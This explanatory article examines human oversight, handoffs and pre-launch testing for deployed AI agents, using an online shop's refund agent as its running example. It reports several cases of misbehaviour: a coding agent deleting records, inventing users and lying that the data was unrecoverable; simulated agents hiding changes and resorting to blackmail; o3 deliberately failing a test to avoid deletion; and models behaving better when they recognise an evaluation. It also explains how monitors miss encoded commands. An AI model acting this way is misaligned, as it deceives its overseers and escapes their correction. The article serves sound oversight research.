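# Human oversight and handoff for deployed AI agents

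## What do oversight and handoff mean for a deployed AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that change things outside the conversation. A shop's agent, for example, can pay a refund rather than just explain the refund policy as a chatbot would. Human oversight is the set of arrangements that let people watch an agent, judge what it does and change the outcome. A handoff is an explicit transfer of a decision or task between agent and human, with the information the receiver needs.

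In a pre-launch review, an organisation tests an agent and signs it off once. It can also keep people involved for as long as the agent runs. How much either approach improves safety depends on how the agent works, particularly on the points at which a person can intervene between the model and its effects.

### The agent loop

Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers, issues refunds and can edit the order database. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The software around the model assembles a text called the context, which contains the shop's instructions, a list of tools and the customer's message. The model reads the context and proposes a tool call to look up the order. The model cannot open the database itself, so the software does the lookup and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the whole context again, including the order. It may next propose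 a $60 refund, and then an edit marking the order as refunded. When the model produces a reply with no tool call, the loop ends and the customer gets an answer.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and calls the surrounding software the harness. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user, and the closing message may mention few of them. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the machine. Similarly, the shop's customer reads that the money is on its way, but the order database may hold other changes that the message leaves out.

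The most important step for oversight is between the model's proposal of a call and its execution. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets developers insert code there to inspect, alter or block the call. If the call is blocked, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A clerk who turns down a $60 refund may therefore next see a proposal for $60 in store credit.

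Written instructions are a weaker barrier than a block in the harness, because they are only text for the model to read. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, retells a case reported by Fortune in which an investor spent days building software with a coding agent from the company Replit. He set limits and wrote the key ones in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, invented four thousand user records, and falsely told him that the lost data was unrecoverable. A harness that withheld the delete command, or held it until a person approved it, would have stopped the deletion however the model interpreted the instructions, provided that no other tool could delete the records.

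An agent can also lose instructions during a long run. When the context fills up, Anthropic's software replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. Anthropic advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the software adds to every request. The sandbox that Bolin describes limits what commands can access, but it covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, so tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits. In the shop, a tight restriction on the database would not limit the payment tool.

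Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, put the whole arrangement into a formula:

S = (M, H, E, U)

S is the deployed system, M the model, H the harness, E the environment S acts on, and U the user or institution that delegates authority to S. In the example, U is the shop, and a clerk who approves refunds acts on its behalf. The customer, who bears the consequences, is none of the four. Two shops can use the same M and run quite different risks if one agent only drafts refunds for a clerk to send and the other pays them directly. Testing the model alone would reveal little about that difference.

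### Where a person can stand

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh (2026) for the research institute Data & Society, distinguishes between delegating action, which is carrying out a task, and delegating discretion, which is judging how to do it. A shop delegates action when it uses ordinary software to pay approved refunds. If it lets an agent decide whether a complaint deserves a refund, it also delegates discretion, and somebody has to check the agent's judgment as well as the payment.

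Before launch, the shop's manager can choose the agent's tools, set a refund limit and test the agent on old complaints. Passi and Singh use "steering" to mean setting limits and giving guidance before a run begins. Steering can happen again before every run, even long after launch.

The harness can hold a refund before the agent issues it and show a clerk an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse that one action. People call this having a human "in the loop", because the agent cannot proceed with the action until the human answers.

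During a run, the clerk can instead watch live cases on a screen and stop one that looks wrong. The human is then "on the loop", meaning the agent acts without waiting, but the human can step in. If the clerk steps away, refunds still go out, whereas with a human in the loop they would wait until the clerk returned.

A person can review the agent's work afterward, for example by going through yesterday's refunds. The shop can easily restore a wrong database entry if it kept a copy, but money sent to a fraudster may be gone. Having a person approve every action beforehand takes away most of the reason for having an agent. It also tends to cause approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many similar prompts, so it may be less safe than it seems.

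In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures that act before or during use and can change what happens. Their term "oversight" includes policy, governance and review after the fact. Control aims to prevent failures, whereas oversight detects them, repairs them or gives people a reason to prevent the next one. By these definitions, the refund limit and the approval prompt are control, while the monthly audit and the company rule about who may raise the limit are oversight.

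They also count red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as oversight, although it happens before launch. Suppose a tester talks the shop's agent into refunding an order that never existed. The shop has learned of a weakness, but preventing harm also requires control, because the agent will do the same tomorrow unless someone changes a permission or an instruction.

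The distinction between oversight and control depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a human inspector at the end of an automated production line. One can describe the inspector as overseeing the line from outside, or as a control inside a larger system of machines and people. They leave that choice to management but ask for a clear account of which risk each measure addresses and how it can fail. Regulation often uses the two words interchangeably, and "human oversight" in the broad sense covers both. The narrower meanings are useful for asking whether a given measure can still stop a payment.

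Manheim and Homewood suggest that organisations with no better measure multiply three rates: coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the shop's reviewers look at 20% of the wrong refunds, recognise 70% of those, and get the money back in half of the cases they recognise. Then 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.07, so the shop corrects 7% of its wrong refunds. Even if the reviewers recognised every wrong refund they looked at, the figure would rise only to 10%, because they would still never see most of the errors. Coverage here has to mean the share of *wrong* refunds that reach a reviewer, which can be well above the share of all refunds that do if the shop is good at picking risky cases for review.

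### Forms of handoff

People and agents pass work to each other in five ways.

| Form | Who starts it | What passes | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Human | A goal, and permission to pursue it | The manager lets the agent settle complaints up to $100 |
| Escalation | Agent or harness | A decision, while the agent pauses | A $400 refund waits for a clerk |
| Interruption | Human | The say over what happens next | A clerk stops the agent as it edits the wrong order |
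| Takeover | Human, after an interruption | The work itself | The clerk finishes the case by hand |
| Return | Human | The work, with news of what has changed | The clerk gives the case back with a note |

In each form, the person overseeing the agent needs both the authority to act and enough information to decide. A clerk who sees only "Refund $400?" can approve or refuse the refund but has no basis for choosing. A clerk watching a detailed live view without a stop button may see the agent making a mistake but can't stop it.

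Deciding how much information to pass along is already difficult when a person first delegates a task to an agent. Passi and Singh watched members of a computational biology laboratory argue over this while testing agents on routine analyses. A sparse prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A full prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions, but the supervisor worried that it would "smuggle a solution" to the agent, leaving the scientists to do the hard part themselves. In one small experiment, the agent did a little worse with the sparse prompt, while the full prompt cost more to run. This is thin evidence, but people face a similar trade-off when they brief a new colleague.

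Interrupting an agent is technically simple. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can interrupt it at any point in the loop, according to the company's *How Claude Code works*. Knowing when to interrupt is harder, and Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

Returning work to the agent gets less attention and carries a risk that is easy to miss. When a user resumes a session, Anthropic's software restores the context of the earlier turns, including the files the agent read and the actions it took, but not what happened after the agent stopped. If the clerk has meanwhile paid the customer through another system, the agent has no record of the payment unless someone adds a note or the agent checks again, and it may well pay a second time.

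### What an overseer needs

A person can hold any of these positions and still be ineffective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They identify four conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for a person to serve that purpose.

- **Causal power.** The person can change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the person's input by default.
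- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the system, the risk and the available remedies to choose an action. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary. The shop's clerk needs the order history and the refund rules, and has to know that refusing one call may produce another.
- **Self-control.** The person can settle on a course of action and follow it through, which includes being able to pay attention. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
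- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. A clerk whose bonus depends on closing cases quickly has a reason to approve whatever appears.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They deliberately leave "sufficient" knowledge and power vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different amounts. An arrangement fails if any condition is missing, but the definition doesn't specify how much the shop's clerk must know, so the conditions are more useful for identifying bad arrangements than for confirming good ones. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the conditions to job design, where a stimulating task and some autonomy support self-control, and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

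On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A clerk who had a button but no way of knowing when to press it was not in a position to prevent the loss, and so is not morally responsible for it. Sterz and colleagues point out that legal responsibility may differ. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who take the blame for failures that others shaped.

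The Data & Society primer has its own list of four: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Control and intervention together correspond roughly to causal power. Knowledge and observation split epistemic access in two, which is helpful because knowing how agents tend to fail is different from seeing what a particular agent is doing now. The list omits attention and intention, but the primer covers them indirectly through its demand that organisations give overseers time, training and authority.

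A case from the biology laboratory shows why observation should be a separate part of oversight. The team asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted error and passed the test. The team found the fault only by reviewing the agent's steps. In the shop, the equivalent would be a refund of the right amount after the agent had matched the customer to an order by surname alone, a method that can fail when two customers share a surname.

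Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control, and much less into knowledge and observation. Their explanation is that a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. They base this on fieldwork and the products they examined, not on an industry survey.

### How much agents do alone

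OpenAI's research staff are unusually heavy users of AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. At that ratio, researchers who spent all day watching one agent each would see about a third of what the agents did. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that by November the agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

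OpenAI's September report found that, over the previous six months, people still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An automated classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. The figure shows that people often helped an agent reach its goal, but not how often they stopped harmful actions or how many they missed. OpenAI's researchers also know the work they hand over, while a shop clerk handling refunds may know much less about databases than the agent does.

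## Can a review before launch guarantee that an agent will behave safely?

A review before launch can find faults and stop a bad release, but it can't guarantee that an agent will behave safely in general. It can support a narrower guarantee, such as that no single refund will exceed $100, if software outside the model enforces that limit.

### The case for testing first

The manager of the online shop has good reasons to test the refund agent before any customer uses it. Tests use pretend money, a fault found then delays the launch, and one fix repairs every copy of the agent. Someone who only watches the live agent will often learn of a new fault after it has harmed a real customer.

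Testing is also cheap compared with an accident. As a made-up example, suppose a review costs $20,000 and there is a one-in-ten chance of a fault that would cost the shop $500,000. The expected loss is $50,000, so even a review that catches only half of such faults saves $25,000 on average, which is more than it costs.

Simulations can reveal faults before launch. Anthropic ran agents in simulated deployments and found them altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Once developers have seen a specific failure, they can measure how often it happens and build a safeguard against it. In earlier simulations, Anthropic found models resorting to blackmail, and it later reported substantial progress on those same tests. Such progress is weaker evidence of how models will behave in scenarios that nobody has written yet.

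### How much a clean test proves

Suppose each run of the agent fails with probability p, the runs are independent, and the test runs are a fair sample of real ones. The chance that all n test runs go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The reviewer wants to know how large p could be before a clean result became less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives, for large n,

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

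By the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 clean runs is 0.1%. An agent that passed that test could still fail 100 times a day at a company that handles 100,000 runs a day. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs.

The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be far lower or even zero. The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were 0.1% or more, at most one such test in twenty would show no failures. A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the limit to about 0.16%. If the team then fixes the fault, the agent has changed, so strictly speaking the count of runs starts again.

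Three million runs of ten minutes each take 500,000 hours of computing. A thousand copies of the agent could finish them in three weeks, but judging the results at one minute a run would take people another 50,000 hours. An automated judge is faster but also makes mistakes. If it misses half of all failures, a clean result limits only the rate of failures it can detect, so the ceiling on the overall failure rate doubles to 6/n. The fruit-fly agent in the biology laboratory passed its test with a faulty method, which is the kind of failure such a judge would miss.

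Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) say in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testing an agent over many steps costs substantially more than testing a system that answers once. They think most organisations that deploy agents cannot afford reliable test coverage.

Long runs make matters worse, because small risks add up. If each action has a 0.1% chance of error and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 actions is

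1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If an agent makes about one error in 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one error in 100 actions is about 10%. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 actions, the agent must make no more than about one error in 100,000 actions. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300,000 actions without an error. Not every error causes harm, since an agent may look up the wrong order, notice, and look up the right one.

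The 63% figure holds only if errors are independent. If the agent instead misreads its task at the start of one run in 1,000 and then gets all 1,000 actions in that run wrong, the average error rate per action is still 0.1%, but only 0.1% of runs contain any error. The shop sees far fewer bad runs, but each is far worse. Copies of the same model also share faults. If a supplier changes its date format, every copy may misread the dates in the same hour, and staff who could cope with 100 failures spread over a day may not cope with 100 at once.

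Correlation also weakens the test. A suite of 3,000 runs may consist of 30 scenarios with 100 small variations each. If the variations of a scenario succeed or fail together, the reviewer has only 30 independent results, and the ceiling on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 18 models were right once and how often they were right consistently. It used 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four closely related ones. On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. When the score required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related prompts, they averaged 85.8%. Part of this drop is expected by chance, since four independent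 tries with a 97% chance of success each would all succeed only 89% of the time. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

These figures don't estimate how often models err in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from starting prompts that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and left out tools to measure the model alone. The results are still relevant to testing an agent. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. A refund agent that judges customers' photographs of broken lamps relies on such perception, and a reviewer who tries each photograph once will see little of the inconsistency.

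### Why real runs differ from test runs

The 3/n bound assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of future runs, which is hard to arrange for an agent. An agent with ten tools that takes twenty steps can call them in 10²⁰ different sequences, not counting the amounts and customer names it might fill in. At a billion tests a second, trying each sequence once would take about 3,200 years. A random sample would be enough to estimate a failure rate, but drawing one requires knowing how often each kind of case will come up, and nobody knows that before launch. Mitchell and colleagues trace the difficulty to the purpose of agents, which are built to handle varied work without step-by-step instructions, so no one can list in advance everything they might do or how they might fail.

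Actions that are harmless alone can do damage in combination. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, gives the example of an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each call looks ordinary, but a run that reads the customer list, exports it and then deletes the original looks like theft. The post promotes a tool for checking actions as they happen, and it overstates the point when it says that such calls would pass any reasonable evaluation, because a tester who thought of this sequence could try it. A review before launch could also ask why one agent has all three permissions, as a commenter on the forum did, but it can still miss harmful sequences that no tester thinks of.

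An agent's failure rate also depends on how customers behave, which can change after launch. A fault that ordinary customers would meet once in a million conversations can occur every time for a person who knows the wording that triggers it. Once that person posts the wording online, the failure rate rises overnight, even though the agent hasn't changed. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an older essay from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite thorough testing beforehand.

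The agent also changes. A change to the model, the harness, the environment or the user produces a system nobody has tested. The shop may switch to a newer model, add a tool for store credit, or reword its refund policy. If the agent keeps notes from earlier cases, its memory changes a little after every run, so later runs depend on earlier ones. CFG adds that further training can undo a model's safety measures for as little as $200.

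Even a careful review may examine a version of the model that is never released. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September using an early snapshot, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November. METR was examining the model's ability to speed up AI research, so its findings would have been little help to a shop trying to predict how the model would handle refunds.

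### Models that recognise a test

A sample of a model's behavior can also be unrepresentative because the model can tell it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models distinguish evaluations from real use. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked a model up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange served a practical need or measured the model's performance.

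Li and colleagues' main score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real exchange. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest. In one experiment, the identity of the model that had written a real-use transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings. Li and colleagues partly correct for this, and they warn that public transcripts may not resemble any one company's traffic.

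Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can recognise a test, but not whether it would consider the possibility unprompted or act on the answer. A model's output is a poor guide to whether it considers the possibility unprompted. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A reviewer who searched its output for such remarks would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

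The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments that add one sentence to a prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% and 53% of runs, respectively. The work took a few days and used one task, chosen because it seemed likely to be revealing, and peralice calls it very tentative. In a similar experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced measured bias in almost all the models.

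Other results point to small effects or none. According to the survey of earlier work in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), strengthening or weakening a model's sense of being tested changes its safety-related behaviour by different amounts in different models, and sometimes in opposite directions. In open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, inserting or deleting written remarks about being tested has at most a small effect on the models' answers. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing so. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker described results in which less awareness of testing went with more misbehaviour, but left open whether one caused the other.

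Anthropic's own checks suggest that recognizing a test can affect what a model does. The company uses tools that read a model's internal states during simulated audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) reports that these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic did not publish how much the choices changed, or whether they changed for the better. The direction matters, since a model might behave well in order to pass, or badly because it takes the scenario for fiction. It might also fail a test of ability on purpose, as in a case O'Brien retells. OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted, worked out the correct answers, and then handed in a failing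 set.

The 3/n bound can be too low if an agent recognises when it is being tested. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of test runs and always behaves well in those, but in the other 20% behaves as it would with customers. Then only 600 of 3,000 clean runs are evidence about real use, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. If the agent recognised every test, clean runs would give no bound, however many there were. Nobody has shown that a model on the market consistently behaves this way, but a reviewer who has only the test results can't rule it out.

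Evaluators have begun to withhold conclusions for this reason. Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage Willison quotes, the company explains that the model often remarked that it was being tested, and that the scenarios were many variations on three basic stories. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because it mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

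Testers can try to make tests harder to recognise. They can take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected the ratings after they had regenerated the last nine messages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with another method. Researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it acted in a test as it did with users. A shop that rents a model over the internet has no access to that internal activity, so it would have to rely on the developer.

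### What software can guarantee

None of these difficulties affects a rule that ordinary software enforces. If the payment service rejects every refund above $100, no single refund can exceed $100, regardless of the customer, the wording or the model. The argument is short enough for a person to check. Money leaves only through the payment service, which compares the amount with the cap before it pays.

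Each part of that argument has to be true. The agent must have no other way to pay, such as a store-credit tool or a database entry that causes another program to send money. It must not be able to edit the cap, which a coding agent with access to the settings file might well do. The service must also read the amount correctly. If the agent sends amounts in dollars and the service expects cents, it will read a $5,000 refund as $50.

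The cap also limits only the size of each refund, so a thousand refunds of $100 would still cost $100,000. To limit the total, the service needs a second rule, say $5,000 a day, and has to keep the running total itself. If two requests arrive at the same moment, it must count the first before it checks the second, or it may approve both even if together they exceed the limit. Software can also enforce rules about the order of actions, for example by recording that the agent has exported the customer list and blocking any deletions afterward.

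The payment service can't enforce a rule that depends on facts it has no access to. It receives an amount and an account number, but not whether the customer's lamp was broken, so it can enforce "no refund above $100" but not "no undeserved refund." A tight cap also delays some legitimate refunds, since an honest customer with a broken $180 lamp now has to wait for a clerk.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that is sometimes cited as proof that nobody can ever show an AI system to be safe. It concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether that program has it.

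Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program would break the refund cap by paying out more than $100. For any program P that pays no refunds, we could write a new program that runs P and then pays $500. The new program would break the cap exactly when P finishes, so the checker could also determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, which means the checker cannot exist.

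Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker that is always right and always answers. People can still prove that a particular program follows a rule, and they do so for small, important programs. A checker can also answer "don't know", or reject some safe programs along with the unsafe ones. The best option is that the shop can put any program behind the cap, so that it never has to predict what the program will try.

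The theorem is also about programs with unlimited memory. An agent with a fixed model, a limited context and a maximum number of steps has a finite number of possible runs, so in principle somebody could check them all. In practice, the shop can't, because 10²⁰ sequences are too many to check and it has no exact definition of a deserved refund.

A review before launch works well for checking the cap. Testers can read its code, look for other routes to the money and try to change the limit. They don't need the agent's cooperation, and it makes no difference whether the agent knows about the tests.

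### Staged release, repeated review and safety cases

Defenders of review can answer much of this by no longer treating review as a single event. One way is to launch in stages. Suppose the company with 100,000 runs a day first gives the agent 1% of the traffic. In three days the agent completes 3,000 runs with real customers, who are a much more representative sample than invented ones. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the company should expect about three failures, and there is a 95% chance that at least one occurs. A full launch would have produced about 300 failures over the same three days.

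A staged release can still miss rarer faults. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs would cause a failure a day at full traffic, but it has only a 3% chance of appearing in the first 3,000 runs. Attackers may also ignore the agent until it is widely used. And a staged release works only if somebody notices the failures, some of which go unreported because the person who benefits, such as a fraudster who receives an undeserved refund, has no reason to complain.

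The choice of early users also matters. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company released one model in two forms in September. The public got Fable, which has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organisations got direct access to the less restricted Mythos. Vetting reduces the chance of misuse, so a clean record among vetted users is weak evidence about everyone else.

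Three days is far too short to detect harms that build up slowly. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends testing for effects on mental health during a gradual rollout, as in clinical trials. Its ten principles for managing agents include "validated deployment" and "runtime assurance", so it recommends checks both before and after launch.

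A second reply is to repeat the review whenever something relevant changes. For the shop, a reasonable list of triggers might look like this.

| Trigger | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model | Any of the agent's choices may differ | Everything |
| A new tool or wider permission | New sequences of actions become possible | The enforced limits, and runs that use the tool |
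| New instructions or a new memory system | The model reads a different context | The cases the change affects, and a sample of the rest |
| New kinds of customer, or many more of them | The test cases no longer match the work | A fresh sample of real cases |
| An incident or a newly published attack | The earlier tests missed something | That failure and close variants of it |

The last trigger can apply even when nobody has changed the agent. In the same system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Gradual change is harder to handle because no single day's difference looks large enough to matter. Setting a fixed date for the next review helps.

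A team that rewrites an agent's instructions every week and does 3,000 test runs each time will never get the upper bound on the failure rate below 0.1% from testing alone, because each week's runs test a slightly different agent. It can count the older runs only if it has reason to think the change did not affect the relevant behaviour.

A safety case sets out such grounds in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has this form. Its argument about misalignment has eight numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also describes how Anthropic monitors its models'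 use inside the company and restricts what they can access, so the case doesn't rest on testing alone.

Critics can see which step of a safety case to attack, which they can't do with a simple pass mark. If a later experiment shows that models behave differently in tests, readers know which claims it weakens. Li and colleagues want developers to publish recognition scores beside safety test results for this purpose. But a safety case is no stronger than its evidence, and its list of limitations won't include an assumption that everyone involved overlooked. Anthropic uses the terms "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" in its claims, which fairly describe what such evidence can support.

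Continuing oversight gives no guarantee either. It covers real runs, so unrepresentative tests matter less, but overseers miss some failures. If an agent fails 100 times a day and its overseers stop 90% of the failures, ten still get through. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the share overseers stop can also fall over time, because long use of capable automation wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires.

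## When should an agent hand a decision to a human?

An agent should hand a decision to a human when the harm prevented by doing so outweighs, on average, the time spent, the delay and the good actions wrongly refused. This depends as much on the reviewer as on the action, and reviewers have limited attention.

### Weighing one handoff

Suppose the shop's agent is about to run a command on the order database. With probability p the command is harmful and costs the shop L. Otherwise it is a good command worth V. If the agent acts alone, the expected value is

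(1 − p)·V − p·L

If a clerk reviews the command first, the review and the delay cost c. The clerk stops a share d of harmful commands, which is the catch rate, and wrongly refuses a share r of good ones. The expected value becomes

(1 − p)·(1 − r)·V − p·(1 − d)·L − c

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the handoff pays when

d·p·L > c + (1 − p)·r·V

The left side is the loss the clerk prevents on average. The right side is the cost of the review plus the value of the good commands the clerk mistakenly refuses.

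Take some invented numbers. A bad command would destroy $50,000 worth of order records, a good one is worth $20, a review costs $5 (six minutes of a clerk's time at $50 an hour), and the clerk wrongly refuses 3% of good commands. Solving for p gives

p > (c + r·V) / (d·L + r·V)

If a clerk catches 80% of harmful commands, the threshold is 5.60 / 40,000.60, or about 0.014%. The handoff is worthwhile when more than about one command in 7,000 is harmful. At the 13.6% catch rate people achieved in one experiment with approval prompts, the threshold rises to about 0.08%, or one in 1,200.

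A weak reviewer raises the threshold for review because each review costs the same but prevents less loss. If 0.05% of commands are harmful, a review costs about $5.60 and prevents an average loss of $20 with the good clerk, but only $3.40 with the weak one.

The inequality compares a handoff only with letting the agent act. The harness could also refuse the command, which earns nothing and loses nothing, so the shop shouldn't let the agent run riskier commands just because its clerks are inattentive. With the good clerk, the best choice is to let the agent act when p is below 0.014%, hand off when p is between 0.014% and about 0.14%, and refuse above that. With the weak clerk, handing off is never the best choice. The agent should act when p is below about 0.04%, and the harness should refuse the command when p is higher.

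For a $60 refund, by contrast, the good clerk is worth consulting only if the chance of a wrong refund exceeds about 12%, and the weak one only above 64%. If the loss is below about $37, the weak clerk's review isn't worth $5 even when the refund is certainly wrong. Reversibility also raises the threshold, by lowering L. If the shop keeps a backup that recovers 90% of the value of a damaged database, L falls from $50,000 to $5,000 and the good clerk's threshold rises tenfold, to 0.14%.

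### What sets off a handoff

Nobody knows p for a particular command to a hundredth of a percent, so developers use triggers as proxies for p or L. For example, Singapore's official framework for AI agents calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and anything beyond a boundary the user has set.

The simplest trigger is a fixed list of actions that always need approval, such as deleting data, sending money or emailing someone outside the company. A list is easy to implement and predictable, and it works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. It mostly reflects how much damage an action could do, and takes little account of how likely that damage is in a given case.

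A list of actions that need human approval can flag harmless actions and miss harmful ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assembled 125 actions by coding agents, weighted toward hard cases. Some only look alarming, such as force-deleting a folder of downloaded packages that the agent can download again. Harmful actions that look innocent include a delete command encoded so that a search for the word "delete" would miss it, and a command that spells the name of a protected code branch with lookalike letters. A developer can instead list the actions the agent may take without approval. Unfamiliar actions then go to a person, but so do many more prompts.

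People may also disagree about what belongs on the list. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as three different reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Overall agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Because a model played all three reviewers, this is only weak evidence of how much human reviewers would differ.

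Limits on money and time cap L by making anything beyond the limit wait for a clerk, so there is no need to estimate p. Like the refund cap, a limit on single payments doesn't stop many small ones from adding up, and it doesn't prevent non-financial damage, such as a leaked address. A time limit can also interrupt a job halfway through. If the harness pauses an agent after two hours while it is moving records between tables, the clerk is left with a database in which some orders exist twice.

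Unusual behaviour is a more flexible trigger. A monitor can flag an agent for reading customer files it has never needed before, even if nobody listed those files in advance. But it may also flag an honest agent that is dealing with an unusual customer, and it may miss a fault that occurs every day. For example, if an agent always matched customers by surname alone, the monitor would classify that as normal.

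Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether models can pick out the decisions in a run that a user would want to check. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each record just before the user gave feedback on one of the agent's decisions, and asked eight models to find that decision from the earlier part of the record. The best combination of model and method scored 0.52 out of 1. The feedback is an imperfect answer key because users don't object to every decision that deserves an objection, but a monitor at that level would miss many consequential decisions.

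### Whether an agent knows it will fail

An agent's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong would be a convenient guide to when to hand off a decision, but its confidence has to be calibrated. This means that of the tasks it gives a 90% chance of success, about 90% succeed.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after their tasks. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. A harness that asked a person only when such an agent put its chances below 50% might seldom ask. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made when reviewing the finished work, although the difference was not always significant. Agents gave the best-calibrated estimates when the prompt told them to look for bugs.

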